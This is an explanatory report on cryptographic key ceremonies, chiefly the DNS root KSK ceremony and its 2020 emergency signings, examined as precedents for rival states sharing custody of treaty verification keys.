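# Multinational key ceremonies as precedents for shared custody of verification keys

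## What is a key ceremony, and why might rival states need one?

A key ceremony is a procedure in which several people together create, use, copy or destroy a cryptographic key that none of them may use alone. They follow a written script while others watch, and they leave a record that outsiders can check. The best-known example protects the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into network addresses. Since 2010, volunteers from several countries have helped sign its topmost level, the root. Certificate authorities, which use their keys to vouch for the identity of websites, also hold ceremonies, and banks have their own routines for secret keys.

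States could also need a key ceremony. If governments agreed to limit an activity, such as nuclear work or AI training, and relied on devices to report from one another's sites, someone would have to hold the key used to authenticate those reports.

### What a signature proves

Nuclear inspection is a simple example. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes electronic seals that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has developed for containers of nuclear material. A loop of optical fibre holds the container shut. Opening the container breaks the loop, and the seal sends a message to the inspectors. That message first crosses a network inside the plant under inspection, where someone might want to change "seal broken" to "seal intact".

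A digital signature exposes the change. The seal holds a private key, a secret number that it never reveals, and gives out a matching public key. To sign a reading, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the reading is altered, and combines it with the private key to make the signature. It sends the reading and signature together. The inspectors compute the hash of the reading they receive and use the public key to check it against the signature. If a single word has changed, the check fails. The plant's staff cannot sign an altered reading themselves, because working out the private key from the public key would take the most powerful computers decades. A valid signature does not prove that the reading is true, because a seal on the wrong container would still sign its reports.

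Sandia's first seals shared one secret key with the inspectors' computer. This saved battery power and allowed simpler electronics, which a suspicious inspector can more easily search for hidden features. But anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one. If several states held such a key, any of them could fabricate evidence against the host of the device. With a key pair, only the device can sign messages, but everyone can check them. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended the public-key method for agreements with many parties, and the test-ban treaty's monitoring body in Vienna, the CTBTO, uses it today. Its April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, covered how to generate key pairs for monitoring stations.

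### The key at the top

Inspectors need to know that a public key really belongs to the seal. Sandia's second generation of seals sent their public keys over the plant's own network. The plant's operator could intercept a key, replace it with its own, and re-sign altered readings with its own private key, and every check would still succeed. Encryption made this harder, but it relied on a shared key that someone might steal.

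Coram and colleagues describe a remedy that Sandia borrowed from the web. The inspectors control a device called a "Signing Authority", which signs a new seal's public key while the seal is still in a safe place, such as the inspectors' headquarters. The inspectors' computers already hold the Signing Authority's own public key, so they can reject any seal that lacks its signature.

The danger then shifts to the Signing Authority's private key. Whoever holds it can certify a counterfeit seal, and the inspectors' computers will accept whatever the counterfeit reports. The seals can also use the authority's signature to tell real commands from forged ones. In a treaty system whose devices enforced rules, the holder of the top key could approve a false rule as easily as a false device. *Cryptography in Safeguards* (2013), a set of workshop slides from Sandia National Laboratories, states that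 if an attacker compromises the certifying authority, "the entire cryptographic system fails". Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, finds the same property in the internet's key systems, where the party at the root can compromise everyone below it.

A verification key here is a signing key of this kind on which the checking of an agreement depends. Its public half serves as a trust anchor, a public key that checking software accepts as its starting point, without a further signature above it. Mathematics cannot prove that a trust anchor is authentic. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, points out that when a key signs its own certificate, the signature does not guarantee that the certificate is authentic. Trust in the certificate rests on the procedures people used to distribute it. Key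 ceremonies exist because, where the chain of signatures ends, people need another reason to believe that the key is the right one and that nobody has misused it.

### Machines, quorums and shares

The private key usually sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds the key and uses it without revealing it. This protects against simple theft, but it doesn't show whether the device is the same one as last time or whether anyone has used it since. *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a ceremony as mostly a way to settle these doubts. Participants check the access logs, the serial numbers on tamper-evident bags and the record of earlier key use, and they stop if any check fails. After the signing, which is routine, they seal everything again, record the new serial numbers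 for the next meeting to check, and publish the recordings.

Ceremonies commonly also require a quorum of at least m of the n keyholders, written "m-of-n". *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) discusses an old puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Every possible group of five must be unable to open at least one lock, and no two groups can share that lock, because together they would have at least six members and still be unable to open the cabinet.

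Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of padlocks. For a 2-of-3 quorum, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets one point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three points have heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. A single point fits a line from every possible starting height, so its holder learns nothing about the secret. A larger quorum of m keyholders uses a curve instead of a line, given by a random polynomial of degree m − 1 whose constant term is the secret. The real scheme does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which leaves every value of the secret equally likely to someone who holds too few points.

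A quorum protects the key against both loss and theft. If a fire destroys two shares under a 3-of-5 quorum and a spy copies two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the key but the spy cannot. Shamir thought the method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", because the choice of m and n determines how large a majority can act and how large a minority can block. Any n − m + 1 keyholders can block.

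The simplest version is vulnerable when the key is rebuilt. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques this way, a machine collects three shares, rebuilds the whole key, signs with it, and destroys it. Someone who had tampered with the machine beforehand could keep the key. Later methods use each share separately to do part of the signing, so the key never exists in one piece.

Quorums can support two rules that people often confuse, dual control, which restricts action, and split knowledge, which restricts information. The payment card industry's standards council, PCI SSC, defines dual control in its *Glossary* as two or more people acting together, with no single person permitted to access or use the key. Under the definitions in NIST's *split knowledge*, no person or team knows the whole key, and someone with too few shares learns nothing about it except perhaps its length.

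Dual control and split knowledge can each hold without the other. If the complete key is on a sheet of paper in a safe with two locks, it takes two people to reach it, but each of them can then memorise it. If two officers type in separate shares that reveal nothing on their own, but leave the machine running, one of them can use it alone that evening. Cutting a key in half doesn't achieve split knowledge, because someone with half of a 128-bit key has only 2^64 possibilities to try instead of 2^128. The card industry's security standard, in the copy that Securitm publishes, explicitly rules out splitting a key this way and requires both protections whenever staff handle unencrypted keys by hand.

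Neither rule makes the keyholders independent. If one employer hires all five and can dismiss them, a quorum of five may amount to a single party. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) treat this as a basic obstacle in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, because distributed-trust systems are secure only if some of the parties are honest, and an organisation that divides a key among its own staff is still one party.

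### Two rivals and a neutral body

Suppose that two rival states sign an agreement and appoint a neutral body to help run it. Each state hosts monitoring devices, and both must accept readings that trace back to the same verification key. Each expects the other to cheat, and may come to suspect the neutral body of favouring the other side. The key, or an orderly succession of replacements, has to remain trustworthy for decades, while governments change, keyholders retire and machines wear out. Sandia National Laboratories advised safeguards designers to assume that a government may be the adversary, with great skill and unlimited time and resources. In this case, the designers would have to assume that of both governments and still produce an arrangement that both accept.

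It helps to ask whether each party can use the key, block its use, destroy it, or observe its use, since a party may have any of these powers without the others.

The quorum is the obvious way to settle who can use the key and who can block its use, but with three keyholders, one from each rival state and one from a neutral body, every option has a drawback. A 1-of-3 rule would let either rival certify its own false devices. A 3-of-3 rule ensures that nobody can be outvoted, but lets either rival halt the system by not attending. A 2-of-3 rule removes that veto, but it lets the neutral body and one state approve a device over the other state's objection. This gives both states a strong incentive to use espionage to gain control of the neutral body's keyholder. Whatever the quorum, whoever controls the building can also block use of the key by locking keyholders out.

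Destruction, unlike blocking, is permanent. Barker and Barker define it as removing all traces of a key, so that no physical or electronic means can recover it. A state that smashes one HSM has therefore only delayed the others if a good backup exists elsewhere. Protection against tampering makes a copy of the key easier to destroy. Sandia's seals erase their own keys when they detect an intrusion, so anyone who can reach an HSM built the same way with a drill can destroy its copy of the key, though not use it. Sometimes the parties will want to destroy a key, for instance when they retire it, and each will then want proof that no copy survives. That is hard to prove, because copying a key does not change it.

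Observation is the weakest power and the easiest to share widely. An observer cannot prevent a false signature, but can expose it, protest, or leave the agreement. This works only if observers can also detect secret uses of the key, such as when someone opens the vault between scheduled ceremonies.

The rivals might avoid much of this by not sharing a key. David Chaum's 1982 dissertation, *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted*, proposed secure vaults to which each of several mutually suspicious groups supplies a part, so that each group need trust only its own part. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia reached a similar result for treaty monitoring in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. His scheme chains together separate authentication channels, one from each party, so that only all the parties acting together could forge data without detection.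 Simmons called this a complete technical solution, though he assumed that the sensors were sound. Separate keys look like the better choice where the only task is to authenticate readings. They help less with decisions, because the parties must still agree on whose approval a device needs before it accepts a new rule, which is the same quorum problem they would face with a shared key.

Most of the evidence on how such arrangements hold up comes from outside arms control. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a project that began in 1999 to authenticate environmental monitoring data for countries that might not trust each other. Its designers looked for precedents in international banking, where the sums at stake gave participants as much reason to care about forged data. They found a close parallel in Identrus, a company that eight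 large US and European banks had just founded to secure transactions among themselves.

Anyone repeating that search now has more examples to draw on. The DNS root has the longest public record of a key that people from many countries help to guard. Certificate authorities show what outside auditors can and cannot establish about a ceremony, and banks have long experience of passing secret keys between institutions that do not share a vault.

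Nobody built these systems for use by hostile governments. Mueller traces how firms, engineers and civil society groups set up the key systems of the web and the DNS from the 1990s onward, after early plans to put state agencies at the top had failed. States take part in these systems but don't control them. The people who run them worry mainly about thieves, dishonest insiders and careless staff. A bank or company that cheats can expect its victims to sue, but a state that seizes a vault on its own territory has much less to fear from the courts.

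## What happens at a DNS root key ceremony?

The DNS root is a short list of the servers to ask about each ending, such as .com or .fr. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for internet users, start from this list, so someone who fed a resolver a forged copy could send its users to false addresses. The original DNS had no strong protection against this. DNSSEC, an extension that adds signatures, protects the root with two keys. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs the list itself. The key signing key (KSK) signs only a small set of public keys, which includes the ZSK. Resolvers that check signatures already hold the KSK's public half as their trust anchor. They use it to check the ZSK, then use the ZSK to check the list. The list also contains a fingerprint of the key for each signed ending, so resolvers can continue checking signatures down to individual websites.

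Verisign, the US company that compiles the list, holds the ZSK and replaces it every three months. This is easy because each new ZSK is signed with the KSK. Replacing the KSK is harder because every resolver that checks signatures must update its copy. The KSK is held by PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names. PTI publishes its ceremony records under the older name IANA. Under ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), nobody who helps guard one of the two keys may help guard the other. The KSK is more valuable to an attacker, since anyone who got a false ZSK signed with it could use that ZSK to forge the whole root.

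The operator uses the KSK about four times a year. Ceremony 59 took place on 13 November 2025 in Culpeper, Virginia, at one of the two key management facilities. The other is in El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* lists one objective, to sign the ZSK for the first quarter of 2026. The timetable allowed three hours from 1 p.m., after check-in and lunch, and kept the next day free in case something went wrong.

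### The request

Preparation for a routine signing begins at Verisign a month or two before the ceremony. In CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Duane Wessels of Verisign describes how the company prepares a key signing request, a file containing the sets of public keys it wants to publish during the coming quarter, and sends it to the operator over an authenticated connection.

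The request divides the quarter into nine slots of ten days, each with its own key set. The KSK signs each set separately, and each signature is valid for 21 days. For the first quarter of 2026, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 January, the second from 11 January to 1 February, and the ninth from 22 March to 12 April. The 11-day overlap gives resolvers time to move from one signature to the next. The first and last slots of a quarter hold two ZSKs instead of one because Verisign changes from the old key to the new one at those times.

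Each signature expires within three weeks, which limits the damage if a false key gets into one slot. But one ceremony signs all nine slots for the quarter, so a false key in every slot would remain valid for the whole quarter.

Signing a quarter at a time also gives the operator room for delays. ICANN requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins, and ceremony 59 took place 49 days before, in November. The last signature from the previous round was due to expire on 10 January 2026, so if the ceremony had failed, the operator would have had about eight weeks to hold another before resolvers began to reject the root's keys.

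### Reaching the key

The operator's staff write a script for each ceremony, and a witness writes the time and their initials beside each step. Opening the safes and activating the key requires at least the people listed below.

| Role | Number needed | Works for the operator or ICANN? | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Yes | Half of the access to the safe room; one of the two keys to every deposit box |
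| Internal witness | 1 | Yes | The other half of the access to the safe room |
| Safe controller 1 | 1 | Yes | The combination of the equipment safe |
| Safe controller 2 | 1 | Yes | The combination of the credentials safe |
| Crypto Officer | 3 of 7 | No | The second key to one deposit box |

A second administrator and a second witness also attend, and stay in the ceremony room while the first pair are in the safe room. A system administrator deals with equipment faults, Verisign sends a representative, and an outside auditor watches. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the operator tries to have four Crypto Officers present so that the ceremony can continue if one cannot do the job.

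The ceremony administrator runs the event and carries out most of the steps. The internal witness checks each step against the script and records any departure as an exception. This check mainly prevents mistakes. An administrator who has performed the steps many times may skip a line or pick up the wrong bag, and a witness whose only task is to follow the script is likely to notice. The check is a weaker defence against organised fraud because both people have the same employer.

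Exceptions are common. A Crypto Officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that ceremony 57, in April 2025, was the first without an exception in the officer's two years in the role. When something unplanned happens, the administrator consults the witness and then decides what to do.

Everyone enters through a series of locked areas, with two-factor checks at the doors and cameras recording. The fourth area is the ceremony room, and the fifth is the safe room, a cage that people can enter only from the ceremony room. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires the administrator and the witness to enter these rooms together and both remain while either is inside, so that neither can tamper with the safes or the equipment alone.

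The administrator and the witness can enter the safe room, but they need the safe controllers, who know the combinations, to open the safes. The safe controllers need an escort to enter the room. Without this separation, two employees could remove the equipment on their own.

One safe holds the equipment, including the HSMs that keep the KSK. The other holds locked deposit boxes containing the cards that activate the HSMs. No one may be controller of both safes, so one dishonest controller can expose either the HSMs or the locked boxes, but not both. If a controller leaves, somebody must change that safe's combination.

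Each deposit box belongs to one Crypto Officer and opens only with two physical keys. The administrator holds a "guard key" that fits every box at the site, and the officer brings the other key from home. Requiring both keys prevents an officer from removing a card unobserved and the administrator from collecting all seven cards alone. The ceremonies have used this arrangement since they began, and *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) describes a common key and a separate key for each officer.

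Each officer's activation card stays in the operator's building, in a numbered, tamper-evident bag inside a locked box, and the officer keeps only the metal key to the box. An officer who loses the key has therefore not lost the card. But the officers' control over the cards depends on a lock in the operator's vault.

The hardware security module (HSM) comes out of its safe in a sealed bag. Participants check the bag numbers against the last ceremony's record, as APNIC described, because an insider could otherwise swap in a device that looked identical but leaked the key.

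To activate the HSM, three of the seven officers' cards go into it one at a time, each with a PIN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a public document, sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card. Protection therefore comes from control of the cards rather than secrecy of the PIN, so no officer can block a signing by forgetting it.

IANA also requires a quorum of officers to stay in the room while the HSM is active, so nobody can use it alone after others have helped unlock it.

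### Knowing what the key will sign

The HSM is connected to a laptop with no network connection. According to Wessels, the laptop starts from a read-only DVD, so it should begin every ceremony in the same state. Staff bring Verisign's request into the room on a USB stick. A program on the laptop checks the request and displays the dates of the nine slots, with a short identifying number for each key.

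The officers cannot tell from these numbers alone whether a key belongs to Verisign. If an insider at the operator had replaced the file on the USB stick with one containing the insider's own ZSK, the bags would still be intact and the right people would still open the right safes. Three honest officers would then activate the KSK and sign a key that let the insider forge the root zone. The controls described so far limit who may use the KSK, and none of them would detect the substituted key.

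For the hash check, the laptop computes a hash of the request. The hash is 64 characters long and hard to read aloud without mistakes, so the program turns each pair of characters into an English word, giving 32 words. Words of two and three syllables alternate so that listeners will notice if the reader skips one. For the request covering the last quarter of 2022, the words began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".

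The operator then checks the identity and proof of employment of Verisign's representative. The representative reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, using Verisign's own record, while the officers and others compare them with the words on the screen. If even one character of the request had changed, the two lists would differ almost everywhere. The administrator tells the program to sign only when the lists match.

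The check works because the two lists reach the room by different routes. If the representative read the words off the laptop's screen, the lists would always match. The operator must also be able to identify the representative, since an impostor could bring the words for a forged file.

Software can do part of this work. Each key set in the request is signed with Verisign's current ZSK, so the program can confirm that the request follows on from the previous one. During the ceremony, IANA's 2022 procedure accepts either this automatic link or a hash read by a known Verisign representative, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. Either way, staff must confirm the hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call, before the request enters the signing system. ICANN's current statement contains the same requirement. If a thief stole Verisign's current ZSK, they could forge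 a request that passed the automatic test, but its hash would not match the one Verisign confirmed.

Neither check helps if someone has corrupted Verisign's systems before the company computes the hash, because the representative would then unknowingly read out the words for a bad request. The officers can confirm that the request in the room is the one Verisign sent, but they have to rely on Verisign for whether its keys are sound.

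The laptop is the other weak point. The HSM signs whatever data reaches it, so malicious software on the laptop could display the right words while sending the HSM a different key set. ICANN therefore requires outside experts to review the critical parts of the signing software and staff to check the software's hash. Isolation from networks makes it harder to interfere during the ceremony or send out a stolen signature. These measures make an attack difficult, but participants still cannot directly see what passes between the laptop and the HSM.

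When a ceremony involves several signing requests, participants need to know that each request is genuine and which outcome it is meant for. The materials for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, held in August 2026 while the operator was preparing to replace the KSK, include logs of four signing runs. These cover different ways the replacement might go, including going ahead, waiting and turning back.

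### Signing and resealing

Signing takes little time. The program produces a file called the signed key response, with one signature for each of the nine key sets, and staff copy it to a USB stick. The operator usually sends it to Verisign the next day. Verisign checks the signatures against the published public half of the KSK, loads them into its own system, and publishes each one when its slot begins. The signature check would fail if the response had been damaged or altered on the way, but it would not reveal an extra signature that someone had made in secret and kept.

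Officers then help deactivate the HSM. ICANN prefers to use cards that were not used in the activation, which tests more of the cards. Before anyone may leave, the HSM and the cards go into new sealed bags and back into their safes. The officers take their metal keys home. Six days after ceremony 59, IANA's cryptographic key manager announced that the records were online (Foley, 2025, *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 59 Materials*).

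### How many people would have to cheat?

It takes at least seven people in four roles to get from the locked safe room to an active HSM. ICANN estimates that the chance of enough of them being dishonest is less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are.

A site needs at least two people for each of the four staff positions, so that one can stand in for the other. If each person has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that a pair includes at least one dishonest person is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that all four pairs do is about one in 11,000. The chance that three or more of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about one in 270. Multiplying these last two figures gives a chance of roughly one in three million that both are true.

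This multiplication is only valid if people turn dishonest independently. That assumption may be reasonable for embezzlers, but not for anyone who can pressure several people at once. If the operator's managers ordered their own staff to cooperate, the four staff positions would count as one, and the officers would be the only real barrier. The estimate would then be closer to one in 270 than to one in a million. The 5% figure also would not apply to an intelligence service that set out to recruit officers.

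The officers matter most in that situation because they are the only people in the table whom the operator does not employ. But they give less protection if the operator can manage without them, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) provides for a case in which they are unavailable.

### The encrypted backup

A fire or hardware fault could destroy a key that exists only inside a few machines. The operator therefore keeps working HSMs at both facilities. Each facility also has two encrypted backups of the KSK, stored beside the HSMs in the equipment safe.

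The backups must be encrypted because they are easier to reach than the deposit boxes. An administrator, an internal witness and one safe controller can open the equipment safe without any Crypto Officer. If the backups were unencrypted, these three employees could copy the KSK and use it anywhere.

The backup design changed when new HSMs arrived in 2024, and IANA's current policy covers both types. The older type backs up the KSK to smartcards, encrypted with a "storage master key". The newer type backs it up to a small HSM, and a "domain key" controls whether one device can copy keys to another. In both cases, the operator divides the key that protects the backup into seven shares, five of which can rebuild it. No person or organisation may hold the complete protecting key.

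The shares belong to seven Recovery Key Share Holders, volunteers who do not work for the operator, ICANN or Verisign. Unlike the Crypto Officers, they take their part of the secret away with them. Each keeps a share in a sealed bag in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and must prove once a year that it is still there. They do not attend routine signings. If one HSM at a site fails, staff can restore it using another. The share holders are required when both HSMs at a site have lost what they need to read the backup.

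Recovering the KSK requires both the encrypted key, which the operator keeps in a safe but cannot read, and the key that protects it, which the share holders can rebuild from their shares. The share holders have no access to the safe. A thief would need to break into the safe and also steal shares from five banks.

The higher quorum makes sense because a successful recovery gives more power than a routine signing. In a signing, three officers activate the key for an afternoon in front of witnesses, and the key stays inside a machine. Five share holders with a copy of the backup could load the key into another machine and sign anything without the officers or the witnesses. However, the higher quorum also makes a recovery easier to block, since three missing share holders can prevent one, while it takes five missing officers to stop a signing at one site.

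The two groups are less separate for the newer HSMs, because ICANN allows five Recovery Key Share Holders "or Crypto Officers" to rebuild the domain key. Some of the people who activate the KSK can therefore also help make copying it possible, though they still need the operator's staff to open the safe.

The KSK survives the loss of shares as long as the HSMs are working. If two shares are lost, the remaining five can still rebuild the protecting key. If a third is lost, the holders can no longer read the backup, but the operator can create a new protecting key with new shares. IANA's 2022 procedure requires all seven holders to attend when this happens. The main danger is that nobody notices missing shares until the HSMs have failed, which is why there is a yearly inventory.

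The backups are most exposed when they travel. After creating a new KSK at one facility, the operator's staff carry encrypted copies to the other facility in sealed bags. If the couriers lose track of a bag, even briefly, IANA requires the operator to treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. No resolver relies on the key yet, so the operator can discard it and create another.

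## Can the operator sign without the international keyholders?

The operator can sign without the international keyholders in an emergency, and it decides what counts as one. In April 2020, during the pandemic, its staff signed nine months' worth of root keys with no Crypto Officer in the building. Four officers had agreed to this and lent their keys. The written rules allow staff to proceed even without any officer's agreement.

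IANA's policy ordinarily requires three of the seven outside Crypto Officers to attend a ceremony. It also requires the operator to have emergency procedures for a ceremony that too few of these volunteers can attend.

### Drilling the boxes

Under IANA's disaster recovery procedure of 3 October 2025, staff can sign without the officers present if a facility is open but the current signatures would expire before the officers can come. Staff first tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary and look for a later date. If no date is early enough, they film the event, write attestations of what they did, and open the officers' deposit boxes with physical keys the officers send in or, if there is no time for that, by drilling. They then check the hash of Verisign's request, sign it and send off the result as usual. Once enough officers can travel again, the operator holds an extra ceremony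 and gives out new keys for the boxes.

Drilling works because the officers' cards stay in the building and their PIN is public, so the locks on the boxes are the only barrier. Kisteleki (2020) therefore called the officer's key "optional" in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a thread on a mailing list for DNS operators.

Cards from drilled boxes activate the existing KSK, so resolvers would accept the new signatures without anyone changing a setting.

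If staff cannot reach either facility, they create a temporary KSK in an HSM somewhere else, sign with it, and publish its public half as a new trust anchor, which resolvers then have to adopt. IANA also prescribes a temporary key if every HSM has failed and the Recovery Key Share Holders are unavailable. Three missing share holders can therefore prevent the operator from restoring the old key from its backup, but not from replacing it.

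IANA limits a "signing disaster" to unforeseen events beyond the operator's control. The Crypto Officers have no vote on whether such an event has occurred, how to respond to it, or what the rules are. The operator's own security staff identify the event, and under ICANN's practice statement the operator's management consents to any departure from the normal controls. The Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, approves the procedures and advises during an emergency. It can also amend the practice statement, effective on publication, and has sole discretion over whether a change is important enough to need advance notice.

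### Ceremony 41

The operator had planned ceremony 41 for 23 April 2020 in Culpeper, where staff would sign the keys for July to September, install a new HSM and replace two of the volunteers. By March, travel restrictions made it doubtful that three officers could get there. In the slide presentation *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, Kim Davies (2020), the president of PTI, called the worldwide spread of roles, which was meant as a safeguard, "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat.

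Staff prepared four options, which ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) of a special board meeting record in order of preference:

- **Option A** was to go ahead as planned, with at least three officers in the room.
- **Option B** was to choose another date and use only people based in the United States. Three of the seven Culpeper officers lived there, so all three would have had to attend, and only two were free on 23 April.
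- **Option C** was to move to El Segundo, near the operator's staff in Los Angeles, and hold the ceremony without the required officers in the room.
- **Option D** was to stop signing the root and persuade everyone who ran a resolver to switch off signature checking before July, when the existing signatures would run out.

Davies could abandon option A, and ICANN's president could abandon option B if it looked unachievable by 8 May. Only the board could choose option D, and only if option C had failed by 19 June. ICANN expected that option D would cause widespread outages and might permanently destroy trust in DNSSEC.

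By 26 March the staff were already concentrating on option C. This option already existed because ICANN had "expressly designed" the facilities to allow staff-only ceremonies after a disaster, but Davies admitted that nobody had clearly defined what would trigger one. The Policy Management Authority therefore revised the rules on 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony. The board approved the plan on 16 April, with every member present in favour.

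The staff still needed three officers' cards, which they could get by borrowing the officers' keys or drilling the deposit boxes. The operator had drilled boxes before, when two volunteers resigned. Myasoedov (2020) objected to both methods on the mailing list, warning that access to the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020) replied that confidence should not depend on the officers alone. Anyone could watch a ceremony, the operator published the footage, software and logs, and outside auditors had given it a clean opinion every year since 2010.

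The operator chose to borrow the keys. A lock on one of its safes had failed in February, and a locksmith had needed about 20 hours to drill through it. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, this made the staff reluctant to drill again.

Four of the seven El Segundo officers sent their keys, one more than the quorum. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. The wrapping was presumably there so that nobody could copy the key's shape through the bag. The bags went separately to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles, who acted as the officers' surrogates. Under the plan, the surrogates would open the bags only during the ceremony, so that each officer could see on video that the key had arrived untouched. Afterwards, each surrogate would rewrap the key and return it by courier.

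According to ICANN's *Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19*, only seven people were in the facility for the ceremony. The Register reported that the officers, who lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, would follow a live video stream and be able to raise concerns over a separate secure chat as the staff worked. The independent auditor would also watch by video.

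The staff signed keys for three calendar quarters, enough to last until early 2021, because nobody knew whether another ceremony would be possible that year. This took little extra effort, since IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists a log for each quarter and the timestamps in the file names span less than 13 minutes.

### The cost of signing ahead

Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, who was a Crypto Officer, pointed out in SearchSecurity's *COVID-19 strains critical certificate authority processes* that signing further ahead gives a thief more time to steal something useful. The operator signs every quarter so that if someone steals a zone signing key, the exposure lasts only about 90 days.

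Verisign had to create the ZSK for early 2021 by April 2020 and keep it secret for about a year. For most of that time, the KSK's signature on it already existed. A thief with both the ZSK and that signature could have forged the root zone during early 2021. The operator cannot recall a leaked signature.

The operator reduced this risk by withholding the later signatures. Under IANA's policy, it may not hand over a batch until every signature in it will expire within 180 days. Verisign must consent to the arrangement, and executives on both sides must approve it. If Verisign had discovered a theft while the operator still held the signatures, the operator could have discarded them and signed a different ZSK. The operator had to guard a stock of signatures that would become valid later, as well as the key itself.

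Signing ahead also gave the officers fewer chances to refuse to take part. They can refuse only when a ceremony is held, and one ceremony produced the signatures that normally take three.

On 16 November 2020, Pavez (2020), the operator's cryptographic key manager, announced that the last withheld batch had gone to Verisign. A month later, Pavez announced a similar plan for ceremony 42 on 11 February 2021, again in El Segundo, where seven local staff would produce nine months of signatures. Together, the two ceremonies would cover the 18 months from July 2020 to the end of 2021. ICANN had hoped to return to normal in 2021, but under this plan the officers did not need to attend another signing until the last quarter of that year.

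### Who holds which power

The emergency rules change the answer to who can use, block, destroy or observe the use of the KSK.

| Party | Use | Block | Destroy | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (PTI, with ICANN's staff and buildings) | Yes, with three officers, or without them in an emergency | Yes, by keeping the safes shut | Yes, its staff can reach every HSM and backup | Yes, at any time |
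| Crypto Officers | Only with the operator's staff | Five of seven can stop a normal signing at one site, but not an emergency signing | No | At ceremonies, in person or by video |
| Recovery Key Share Holders | No | Three can stop a recovery from backup, but not a signing or a new key | No, though the loss of three shares makes the backups unreadable | Through the public video and records |
| Verisign | No | Yes, for the published root, by withholding its request or not publishing the result | No | At ceremonies, and by checking the signatures it receives |
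| Host state (the United States) | Only by making the operator's staff cooperate | Yes, by closing both sites | Yes, by seizing both sites | Through the public record, or by entering the sites |

Verisign can block the operator more effectively than any of the volunteers can. Even after drilling the boxes, the operator would need Verisign to supply a request and publish the signatures. However, Verisign works under a contract with ICANN, and PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) gives it only an advisory role in deciding on an emergency KSK replacement. Verisign also can block only signatures meant for the public root zone, so a dishonest operator could sign its own ZSK and send forged answers to a few chosen resolvers without involving Verisign.

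In 2020, ICANN had to consider that others could close the sites. It discussed special guidance with the US government in case it needed help keeping access to them. The company that provides the buildings could also have shut them, and ICANN planned to appeal to the company's senior managers if it did.

### Outside witnesses or joint control?

Joint control means that no party, including the operator, can use the key alone. The DNS root does not meet this standard. Its Crypto Officers are outside witnesses who can also slow the operator down.

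If the officers thought the operator was about to misuse the KSK, they could refuse to attend the ceremony. Five of the seven at each site would have to refuse, because the operator could otherwise move the ceremony to the other site. IANA's emergency procedure applies when officers are "unavailable", and it does not distinguish between stranded officers and protesting ones. The operator could treat the boycott as an event beyond its control, wait until the signatures were close to expiring, and drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes. On the usual timetable, the officers would gain six to eight weeks, which is long enough to alert the public or go to court, but the operator could still sign at the end of that time.

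The operator has never signed without the officers' consent. In 2020 it signed without them in the room, but the four whose keys it used had consented, and any of them could have refused to mail a key. That case shows that the operator can sign without the officers present, but the only evidence that it can sign without their consent is in the written rules.

They can also argue that everyone would notice an override. Drilling takes time and ruins locks, and IANA requires staff to film it. The design relies on this visibility. According to Davies, the design guards mainly against undetected access, because the operator can replace the KSK if it learns of an intrusion. Replacing the key is a poor remedy for misconduct by the operator, however, because the operator would create the new key itself.

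Outsiders can also see less after the ceremony than during it. Kumari (2020) pointed out on the mailing list that even if the staff drilled the boxes on camera and everything went perfectly, they would still hold the keys to the new locks once the cameras were off. Numbered seals could show whether anyone had reopened the boxes, but the same staff would sign the seals and hold the keys. Kisteleki concluded that nobody could prove afterwards that the staff had behaved well, and that the arrangement needed some trust. Borrowed keys reduce this problem if each goes back promptly to its owner, but they open a box without leaving any damage.

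The other defence is that the people who run resolvers could in principle refuse to accept a new trust anchor, since the operator cannot force its key on them. How effective this defence is depends on which key the operator uses.

If staff drill the boxes and sign with the existing KSK, the threat has almost no force because there is no new trust anchor to refuse. The software cannot detect whether three officers were present for a signature. Resolver operators could protest only by removing a key they already trust, and they would lose DNSSEC's protection unless they had another key to replace it.

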